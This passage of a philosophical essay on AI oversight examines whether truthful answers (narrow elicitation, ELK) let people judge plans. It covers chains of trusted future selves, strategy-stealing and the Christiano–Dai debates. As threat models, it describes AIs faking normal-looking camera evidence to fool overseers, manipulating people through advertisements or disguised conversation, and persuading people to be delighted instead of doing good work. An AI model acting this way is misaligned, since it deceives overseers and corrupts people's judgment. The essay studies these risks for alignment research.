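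Brown's result seems right for the definition it uses, but it weakens the sufficiency claim less than it weakens the philosophical project. The result concerns whether one ranking can serve everybody in every situation, whereas overseers only have to choose among the plans in front of them. Abe can use his own ranking even if Bert doesn't share it. If the descriptions of the polite guest's options include which chairs are left free, dominance is no longer a problem. And if every plan breaks an absolute rule, the overseer needs a better plan, which truthful answers can't guarantee.

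### Rules under uncertainty

Some critics accept that the restated theory gives the right verdicts but think it gets the explanation backwards. They hold that a broken promise is a bad outcome because breaking promises is wrong. An overseer who only has to pick a plan could ignore this dispute if the AI were always certain, but the AI will often have to report a probability. In those cases, following a rule against breaking promises can favor a different plan than counting broken promises as bad outcomes.

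Suppose a plan brings a benefit worth 10 and has a probability *p* of killing an innocent person. If the overseer counts the killing as a loss of *W*, the plan is worth

10 − *pW*.

With *W* at one million, the overseer should approve the plan if *p* is below one in 100,000. But the overseer should then also approve a plan that is certain to involve a killing if its benefit is above one million, and someone who believes in side constraints wouldn't accept that. Making *W* infinite avoids this, but then any probability above zero rules out the plan, and an honest AI will seldom put the risk at exactly zero.

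The overseer could instead set a limit on the risk and compare benefits only among plans that stay under it, much as the Scientist AI guardrail does. This respects the constraint reasonably well. But someone still has to choose the limit, and no fact about the plan determines what chance of killing someone is low enough.

### Preferences that asking defeats

Suppose an honest AI seats guests at Sen's garden party. If it shows a guest to the best chair, the result is worth 10 to the guest. But if it describes the options and asks the guest to choose, choosing the best chair is worth only 4, so the guest politely asks for the second-best chair and gets 7.

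To put this generally, let *V*(*x*, *p*) be the value to a person of getting result *x* through process *p*. Consulting them fixes the process as "I chose this after hearing about the options". They can then get at most

max over *x* of *V*(*x*, consulted),

which is 7 in this example, while the maximum over every combination of result and process is 10. The AI could truthfully explain the difference and offer to choose for the guest. But if the guest says "Yes, give me the best one", the guest has chosen it after all. Good's theorem doesn't cover this situation, because it assumes that getting information leaves the options as they were.

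People can have the same problem with questions that matter much more than chairs. A mathematician may want to find a proof without help. Others may want to work out for themselves whom to marry or whether to believe in God. Once the AI has told them the answer, they can't reach it unaided, even if it is right and they would have reached it anyway. Their wish to deliberate in their own way also affects plans to postpone hard questions (see "Leaving the hard questions to people's later judgment").

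Some people don't want anyone to predict them. The narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground* (1864) says that if all his behaviour could be calculated in advance, he would go mad on purpose to prove that he was not a piano key. Few people feel this so strongly, but many might dislike learning that a computer knew whom they would marry. Several of the best ways to make truthful answers useful depend on predicting people. An AI has to predict people's reactions to say what they would regret, and a learned judge works by predicting its overseers' verdicts.

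People can often protect these preferences by not asking. The mathematician can leave the AI alone until the proof is finished, and the sufficiency claim doesn't require anyone to ask about everything. This works well when the decision is personal and a mistake would do little harm. It works less well when an overseer has to decide whether to approve an AI's plan, because the overseer can't judge a plan without hearing about it. It also fails when somebody else asks. If Ana asks the AI how Ben will vote, the AI has to predict Ben's vote, whatever he would have preferred.

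People could also give the AI general instructions in advance. The guest could tell it, weeks before the party, "Seat me wherever you think best." A married couple could tell it not to mention their prospects unless one of them is in danger. The guest would then have some part in the choice, but much less than if they had asked for a particular chair, and might value the result at 9. General instructions therefore preserve much of the value that consultation would destroy. But the AI then has to judge which seat is best, or which news is serious enough to mention, and that requires more than answering questions truthfully.

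### Acts that people rule out whatever follows

Brown mentions a doctor who could kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save others. A doctor with an absolute rule against killing patients will refuse whether the organs would save two people or 50. So an honest forecast of the number is worth nothing to this doctor, in Good's sense, though the doctor still gets what they want by refusing.

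Absolute rules therefore show that people sometimes need answers about the act itself, such as "Does any step of this plan kill a patient?", not that truthful answers mislead them. An honest AI can answer that question easily. "Did the patient consent?" may be harder if the patient signed a form in a hurry while in pain. Narrow elicitation covers only questions with unambiguous answers, and much of what people care about in a process is less clear. For example, Frey and colleagues report that people judge procedures by whether officials seem impartial, treat them with dignity and let them have a say.

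The AI can still describe what happened. It might report that officials met the residents twice, listened for 40 minutes each time and changed nothing afterwards. The overseer can then decide whether that was respectful. This division of labour is sensible, but it takes more of the overseer's time than a yes-or-no answer would.

Delegation also makes rules about one's own conduct harder to apply. Suppose Abe approves a plan in which his AI breaks an agreement it made with a supplier on his behalf. Abe may be unsure whether he has broken a promise or only failed to prevent an AI from breaking one. He can know every detail of the agreement and still be unsure, because the answer depends on how far he is responsible for acts he approves.

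### The cost of counting processes as consequences

If "consequences" includes how results come about, truthful answers are still enough in most of these cases. People can learn from them whether they would be living in an experience machine, whose promise a plan would break, and who had a say in it. Broadening the definition doesn't help when asking spoils what the person wanted, or when a rule depends on an unclear idea such as consent. Neither problem is likely to stop people from avoiding a catastrophe, since few would object to being warned of one. Both matter more for the ambitious claim that truthful answers get people what they would want on reflection, because many people might, on reflection, want to run more of their lives without advice.

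The wider meaning also loses part of the original argument's appeal. Overseers of the SmartVault could judge a plan just by what happens to the diamond, but if they care about the process, they have to consider the actions too. Brown defines the outcome of an act as an entire possible world, and nobody can read a full description of one. General questions such as "Does any step deceive anyone?" can save overseers a lot of effort, but they only cover wrongs that the overseers think to ask about.

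Brown's paper starts from the worry that consequentialism would become empty if it could absorb every possible duty. The sufficiency claim faces a similar risk. It is interesting if it means that people can choose well by knowing what each plan would lead to. The claim becomes much harder to deny if "consequences" means everything about a plan that could matter to anyone, but overseers then have to work out which of those things matter to them before they can ask about them.

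## Leaving the hard questions to people's later judgment

Overseers may not need to know everything that matters to them before they use a powerful AI. In the appendices to their report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), Christiano and colleagues suggest that people could ask only whether they will be safe and free to keep thinking, and leave the harder questions to the wiser people they hope to become. Truthful answers to these simpler questions might then be enough, even though nobody today can say what a good distant future looks like.

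Christiano and colleagues compare people to the diamond in the SmartVault. Just as a guard only has to know whether the diamond is still there, overseers can ask whether people will be alive, healthy and happy without deciding what makes a life go best. These questions have borderline cases, but they argue that nobody has to settle them, because if a plan makes it unclear whether people are still alive, something has already gone wrong and overseers can reject it.

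This makes vagueness a reason to say no, which is sensible when a mistake could be permanent. The drawback is that it would also delay people who want to create a borderline case on purpose. Someone who wanted to replace their brain, piece by piece, with something more durable would have to wait until later people had decided whether the change was good.

### Why people look safe

Suppose an AI predicts that if it carries out a plan, a camera will show a family eating dinner next week. The ordinary explanation is that the AI kept the family safe, they went on living as usual, and a working camera recorded them. Overseers want to distinguish this case from others that would produce the same footage. The data might not come from the camera. The camera might be pointing at a moving picture, at robots built to look like the family, or at actors trained to seem happy. Or the real family might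 be at the table, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

In each of these alternatives, someone has to work to keep the scene looking normal. A video could show almost anything, so it shows a family dinner only because someone made sure of it. Christiano and colleagues would accept even the answer that the scene looks normal by chance, because that answer is enough to warn people that the ordinary explanation is false.

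Asking why something looks the way it does also avoids some philosophical puzzles. If somebody replaces a chair piece by piece between 7:05 and 7:06, people can argue about whether it is still the same chair. But the explanation that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it is plainly false.

The same test works for some of what people say. If Alice asks Bob for the capital of France and he says "Paris", she assumes he remembers it from school. If a machine has taken over the relevant part of his brain and supplied the word, her explanation is wrong. But if she asks him for a number between 1 and 10 and he says "7", her only explanation is randomness. Tiny machines could have pushed him toward 7, and narrow elicitation would still allow the AI to answer "randomness". So the test detects interference only where people already have an explanation that the interference would make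 false.

Christiano and colleagues also imagine asking an AI to make a strawberry from scratch. There may be no clear answer to whether the result is really a strawberry, because nobody has defined which arrangements of atoms count. People could instead ask for a strawberry with an ordinary history, one from a plant that grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. Christiano and colleagues hope to check human thinking in a similar way. Nobody can say exactly what good thinking is, but people may be able to tell whether they would accept the steps that led from today's thinkers to future ones.

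### Choosing whom to trust, one step at a time

An AI that knows which plans will keep people safe still has to choose among many of them, and some will have effects for centuries. Overseers can't simply ask how good those effects would be, because that question is far outside the scope of narrow elicitation. To judge whether some alien form of life matters morally, for example, people might need ideas that nobody has had yet.

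Christiano and colleagues therefore propose a way for people to pass the question on. Suppose Nina, the cellist with headaches, uses it to guide her AI:

1. The AI considers many possible futures. In one it locks her door tonight, and in another it doesn't. Each contains a possible Nina of tomorrow.
2. Nina asks simple questions about what happens to each of them over the next 24 hours, and picks the one she would most trust to make decisions. If one has eaten and the other has missed a meal, she will probably pick the one who has eaten.
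3. The AI predicts whom that person would pick in turn, from the same set of possible futures, then whom the next person would pick, and so on for a very long time.
4. The AI predicts how much the last person in the chain would like each action it could take now, and takes the one that person would like best.

To put this more exactly, let *h*ₙ be the *n*th person in the chain, and let *T*ₙ(*h*) be how much *h*ₙ would trust person *h* with the decision. Then

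*h*ₙ₊₁ = the *h* for whom *T*ₙ(*h*) is highest.

Each person in the chain judges only a short stretch of time, but the last may have had centuries to develop ideas that Nina lacks. Nina makes only the first choice. The AI predicts the people after her and what they would choose, so it can act tonight on a judgment that nobody has reached yet.

Nina would normally pick a near-future version of herself, because she trusts people who are much like her. She could also choose someone else if she were about to die or thought they would decide more wisely, and she could even choose a machine. If she worried that the most impressive candidate might be a bad choice for some hidden reason, she could divide her trust among several people. Two AIs could debate which person she should choose, and use ELK to settle their factual disagreements.

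The real proposal would be more complicated. The AI can't know exactly what will happen tomorrow, so Nina has to choose between probability distributions over people. Someone further along the chain might also find that every available future is bad because the AI can't get them food that night, and wish it had bought some the week before. The AI should learn from that wish now, while it can still buy the food. Christiano and colleagues think such problems are solvable but don't solve them. They offer the procedure to illustrate why narrow elicitation might be enough.

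Proponents of this approach argue that an AI hardly needs to predict what people will think after centuries of reflection, which may seem an absurd thing to expect of it. Whatever those people turn out to want, they will probably be unhappy if they are dead or powerless. A rough prediction is therefore enough for the AI to work out that it should keep people safe, gather resources on their behalf and wait to hear how to use them. A hostile AI that gathers resources for its own future copies has to do similar long-range reasoning, so the friendly AI's main extra task is to understand what Nina means by "safe" and how she wants to change.

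The proposal rests on four stated assumptions:

- An AI can fairly easily keep people safe and reasonably happy while it carries out complex plans to gain influence and keep options open.
- People will accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for them to work out what is good, and meanwhile look after the basics.
- The AI can reason about what people want, and what future people will say, at least as well as the ELK report does.
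- The people involved are basically reasonable and can follow reasoning of the same difficulty.

The last assumption is the most doubtful, because small mistakes can add up. Suppose that each day the person in charge has a one-in-10,000 chance of making a choice from which the chain never recovers. The chance of at least one such choice is about 31% over ten years and 97% over a century. Christiano and colleagues accept this danger and reply that people already live this way. Anyone who hopes to be wise in old age depends on a "bucket brigade" of earlier selves, each handing over to the next. People can still change slowly and carefully, as they would without AI.

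That is a fair reply to anyone who expects the plan to be perfect. But ordinary life has other safeguards. If Nina becomes a fanatic, her friends argue with her, and she controls little beyond her own affairs. In the procedure, her chain directs a powerful AI, so it may matter much more if she goes wrong.

Nina's headache treatment shows the procedure's uses and limits. Nina now would rather trust her untreated self than her treated self. Before starting a six-month trial, she could arrange for an untreated friend to decide whether it continues, to keep it from becoming permanent.

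Slow change is harder to handle. Suppose the treatment came as 1,000 daily doses, each moving Nina's tastes a thousandth of the way from the cello to the lake. Each day's Nina might happily trust the next, who is almost the same as her and has slightly fewer headaches. After 1,000 days, she would be the woman whom today's Nina would have refused to trust. But growing up is also a series of small changes, and people are often glad of the result. The procedure lets Nina judge each step, but it doesn't show whether the overall change was growth or loss.

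### Gathering influence before deciding how to use it

While people spend decades thinking, a rival could take everything. The first two assumptions are meant to rule this out, and Christiano and colleagues describe them as roughly what Paul Christiano had earlier called strategy-stealing.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019) describes a world where unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the rest. The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much influence. That influence must also be *flexible*, meaning that people can decide later what to use it for. If the humans form 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, then by symmetry each of the 100 players should expect 1% of the future, so humans would keep 99% of it without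 having decided what they want.

The idea is most plausible for earning money. If an AI that wants paperclips finds a profitable business, an AI working for Nina can copy the business and put the profits in her account. A plan that relies on finding allies is harder to copy, because people can copy it only if their values are at least as common as their rival's. A majority can therefore copy a minority's plan, but not the other way round.

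Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and considers failure to align AI the most important. Several of the others would matter even if every AI that worked for people were honest:

- **Human needs.** An AI that only wants paperclips can threaten people with a plague, and people can't make the same threat in return.
- **Changed minds.** If an AI's goal is to do whatever Nina wants, an enemy can redirect it by changing what Nina wants.
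- **Threats.** A group with 1% of the power might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half. A majority that cares about the world can't copy that strategy.
- **Present pleasures.** If the AI spends everything on influencing the future and humans spend only a tenth of what they have, the AI's share of that spending rises from 1% to about 9%.

He concludes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is close enough to serve as a working assumption. He adds that a large majority doesn't have to copy a dangerous minority, because it can often stop the minority instead. That helps with the third problem if the majority can act before the minority can carry out its threat.

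Wei Dai replied in the comments on Christiano's post that two parts of the plan conflict. To stay safe, the AI is supposed to respect its user's short-term preferences. But users make mistakes, and they may not understand the best strategies well enough to approve them. An AI that respects those limits will fall behind one that plans brilliantly for a fixed goal.

Christiano answered that he meant broad wishes, such as a wish to gain influence that the user can direct later, rather than wishes like "start a car company". Dai objected that Christiano's earlier work described much narrower preferences, such as avoiding inconvenience when scheduling an appointment. In Dai's view, the argument relied on narrow preferences to show that the AI was safe and on broad ones to show that it could compete. Christiano explained that he intended the narrow versions for a stage of training, and that the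 final AI would serve what users would prefer on reflection.

This clears up much of the apparent inconsistency, but it makes the plan more demanding. Christiano points out that users may be unable to tell whether they are in control. The AI therefore has to work out what they would count as being in control if they understood more, and a report of plain facts won't always settle that. The answer is obvious when a rival is emptying Nina's bank account, but less obvious when her AI has made her rich by running a business so complicated that she can only say yes to its suggestions.

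### The ten-second advertisement

The chain also goes wrong if somebody subtly manipulates the people in it. *Subtle manipulation* influences a person's later conclusions in a way the person can't recognise as manipulation before or after. Nina can tell whether tomorrow's Nina has eaten, but not whether a clever acquaintance has steered her toward beliefs she would otherwise have rejected.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of a ten-second advertisement, designed by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible. A viewer notices nothing odd, but five years later, after what seems like ordinary reflection, decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their life to making them. If the AI judges outcomes by people's later conclusions, it will count this as a great success. Narrow elicitation gives no warning, because people can't distinguish a clever plan that works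 in ways they don't understand from random events.

The proposed remedy is for the AI to average the conclusions people reach across futures that look equally good to them today. The AI doesn't have to detect the manipulation, but the remedy relies on such manipulation being rare unless someone carefully arranges it. The viewer could have watched any of a great many advertisements and had no strong preference between them beforehand. In almost all of those futures, the viewer ends up thinking that a world full of paperclips would be bad.

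With invented numbers, suppose there are 1,000 possible advertisements. After 999 of them, the viewer would rate a world full of paperclips at 1 out of 10, and after the marketer's they would rate it at 10. Someone who has seen the marketer's advertisement gives the paperclip world full marks, but the average is

(999 × 1 + 1 × 10) / 1,000 = 1.009.

The AI would therefore not treat the paperclip world as a success, and nobody has to discover how the advertisement works.

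How good the average is depends on which futures go into it. Suppose two AIs want paperclips, and the second will show its own advertisement if the first one's fails. If Nina's AI varies only what the first AI does, the viewer ends up loving paperclips every time, and the average is 10. Christiano acknowledges this problem and hopes to vary every AI's decision at once. He thinks that isn't much harder than varying one decision, which is already difficult.

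To do any of this, people need answers to counterfactual questions, such as "What would I have concluded if I had seen a different advertisement?" These are relatively easy to answer when Nina's own AI chooses the advertisement, since it may have predicted the effect of each option first. They are much harder when an adversary chooses, because Nina's AI may know that a marketer picked the advertisement without knowing which others the marketer considered. Christiano and colleagues hope that the general reasoning that lets the AI predict the marketer's success will also let it estimate what would have happened otherwise. They call this plausible but far from certain.

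Even a full solution to ELK might not supply these answers. Friedl and colleagues define the problem so that each question is about the value of one variable in the AI's environment. "Does Nina like paperclips?" fits that form, but "Would Nina like paperclips if the marketer had chosen differently?" is about a world that never existed. An AI that answers the first question honestly might have no clear belief about the second.

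### When the unusual future is the right one

Averaging can also give the wrong answer when nobody is manipulating anyone. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people can think clearly only in a certain kind of air. If the mixture changes a little, they feel fine but slowly lose their judgment, and an outside observer may not notice. Suppose the AI considers ten possible atmospheres and people stay sane only in the ordinary one. People then hold strange opinions in nine of the ten futures, so the average favours those opinions and makes the sane ones look like the result of manipulation.

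Their answer is to start from the average but let good reasons override it. One reason is that a situation closely resembles the conditions humans have always lived in, which would favour ordinary air. They don't favour whatever would happen by default, because an adversary may already have shaped the default. They see this less as an alignment problem than as a general danger of rapid change, which people could handle by moving slowly.

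The rule seems reasonable for air and food but is harder to apply to ideas. Widespread reading was once a new condition that led people to unusual conclusions, and an AI that preferred familiar conditions might have discouraged it. The AI would have to know whether a new condition damages people's thinking or improves it, and that is close to the question the plan was supposed to leave until later.

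Dai raised a similar worry about the averaging itself, asking why it wouldn't also filter out good arguments. Suppose that in one of 1,000 conversations Nina might have this year, a friend shows her that she has been badly wrong about how to treat animals. She changes her mind in that future but not in the other 999, which is the same pattern the advertisement produced.

Christiano agreed. The method would filter out anything that greatly changes people's values unless they specifically want it. People can ask to hear certain arguments, just as they can ask for food instead of a random arrangement of atoms. But if they can't tell whether a friend is helping or manipulating them, he said, "you're on your own". He suggested they might think separately until they were wise enough to judge, talk only with people they trusted, or agree early on not to use powerful AI advisers. Dai, who had thought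 the proposal was more ambitious, accepted the clarification.

A filter like this protects Nina's present values much better than it improves them. That suits someone who mainly wants to avoid catastrophe, but it is less suitable for someone who hopes to become wiser, because many people's best changes of mind came from books and friends they found by chance.

### Who should judge a future

Suppose Nina's AI asks the people in each possible future how happy they are with what it has done. It might then find that persuading them to be happy is easier than doing a good job, since earning money in a competitive economy is hard and flattery is cheap. With invented ratings out of ten:

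| Plan | Rating from people in that future | Rating from people outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Build up resources that people control | 7 | 7 |
| Build up little and persuade people to be delighted | 10 | 2 |

An AI that decides by the first column will choose persuasion. Christiano and colleagues therefore want people to judge only futures they don't live in, so that manipulating the people in a future can't improve its score. The judges could live in a different possible future and use the AI's honest predictions to learn about the one they judge, much as today's overseers learn about plans for the SmartVault.

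The separation works only if outsiders can understand what they are judging. A researcher who broadly sympathised with the ELK report pointed out that the paperclip example is too easy, since anyone can see that something has gone wrong when the whole world is obsessed with paperclips. A real future might have new technologies, customs and beliefs that look strange from outside. Judges might be unable to tell whether people there are happy because life is good or because somebody has manipulated them. They would be tempted to go by how happy those people claim to be, and the AI would again gain by making people easy to please. This could also happen less visibly if judges relied mostly on reports from people living in that future.

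Christiano agreed with most of this. He accepted that people in 2022 couldn't judge a realistic distant future, and that simply deferring to the people in it would bring the problem back. He disagreed about how hard the necessary judgments would be. People in 2022 could trust someone in 2029 to assess 2030, provided someone in 2028 had confirmed that 2029 was going well, and so on back to 2022. Each judgment would resemble an ordinary decision about what to do tomorrow. People could also list the influences they wanted and have the AI keep out the rest, instead of examining every influence for signs of manipulation.

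Christiano called the process "a bit scary" but no worse than the way people already plan their lives a year at a time. This seems a good answer when the world changes slowly enough for each year's people to understand the next year's. If AI speeds up change until a year brings as much novelty as a century once did, people will have to take shorter steps or keep their own surroundings stable while things change elsewhere. Christiano preferred the second option, and imagined people leading recognisable lives and taking their time. He admitted that he had little confidence that people would do this well, and that social influences would be hard to list because they are mixed up with competition.

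### Thinking while others compete

Christiano would prefer that AI systems compete on their owners' behalf, earning money and defending them, while the owners decide in peace what kind of people they want to become. Dai doubts that competing and deciding can be kept separate, because both involve conversation.

Suppose someone instructs an AI to talk to Nina over several years, in a friend's name, to maximise the chance that she adopts an ideology and spreads it. Each message looks like normal conversation. Christiano replied that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as writing one, so an equally capable AI on Nina's side could predict its effect and warn her. But Dai pointed out that the manipulation might rest on a philosophical mistake that neither Nina nor her AI can identify. If her AI treated unexpected changes of mind as suspicious, her friends might keep their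 new ideas to themselves. Moral progress would then depend more on what the AI expected than on people's own thinking.

Christiano mainly hoped that people would put off the most important moral discussions until the dangerous period was over. He was less sure that they would, since many might keep arguing online and tell their AI not to interfere. Waiting can also hurt the weaker side. If two groups talk at a human pace while their AIs compete at full speed, one may become far more powerful before they reach an agreement. They will then have lost the chance to promise each other fair treatment while neither knew who would win.

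Dai also worries about the opposite problem, that people may think badly when free from competition. In Dai's account, good habits of reasoning spread partly because societies conquered others or copied successful rivals. People also argue partly to show that they are clever or loyal. Without outside pressure, their standards might drift like fashions in clothing. Christiano agrees that competition is a useful check and that removing it is frightening, but he sees little evidence that societies would get permanently stuck.

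Dai and Christiano gave rough estimates of how much of the future's potential value people might lose through bad deliberation. Dai thought it could easily be more than half. Christiano guessed 10% from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid and another 10% from harder ones. These are personal judgments that no experiment comes close to testing. But even Christiano's lower estimate is a large loss for a plan that relies on later people to get things right. Both thought the problem received far too little attention.

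### Earlier objections under this plan

Leaving questions until later removes some of the earlier difficulties. Nina doesn't need settled preferences about the distant future, and no overseer has to judge a century of consequences in a short time. Instead of one fully informed Nina who has experienced every possible life, the plan relies on a long series of people who each know slightly more than the one before, and who are less likely to seem like strangers to each other.

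It doesn't guarantee that the series can end in only one place. One critic of the ELK report objected that people have no single state of "knowing all the facts", since different ways of informing them can lead to different judgments. Christiano replied that the AI only has to avoid answers that are unambiguously bad, and that a plan is probably acceptable if people could reasonably approve of it after learning the facts in some order. The critic answered that people sometimes make catastrophic judgments, and that a search for plans they would approve of may lead directly to those cases. Christiano's reply therefore works better for a choice between two decent lives than for a plan that an AI has selected from billions.

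Leaving the hard questions to later people only postpones the problem of missing concepts. They may understand things Nina has no words for, but they can't recover what she has already allowed the AI to destroy, like the crushed fossils in the quarry. A general instruction to keep options open helps, and an AI could follow it by leaving large areas untouched. But it can't gather resources without disturbing something, so it has to guess which losses later people would mind most.

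The problem of limited time shifts partly from actual people to the AI's model of them. Nina answers a few questions about tomorrow, and the AI predicts her other answers. If she tends to trust confident people too much, an accurate prediction will repeat that mistake at every step of the chain. The wording of the AI's questions to the predicted people also matters. The AI could average the results over several wordings, as it would with the advertisements, but somebody has to decide which wordings count as equally fair.

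People who care about reaching their own conclusions should like the plan better than most alternatives, since it gives them time and leaves the final decisions to them. It would still bother people who dislike being predicted. The AI can bother them less by predicting only that they will want to be alive and in charge, a prediction it could make about almost anyone.

The plan does least to resolve conflict between people. Christiano and colleagues describe it for one person and suggest that it would work much the same way for a group, such as a firm or a neighbourhood. But the three friends who couldn't agree on a holiday might also fail to agree on whom to trust. Each could have a separate chain and a third of the resources, which would work for holidays but not for decisions that affect all three, such as whether to build a dangerous machine next door.
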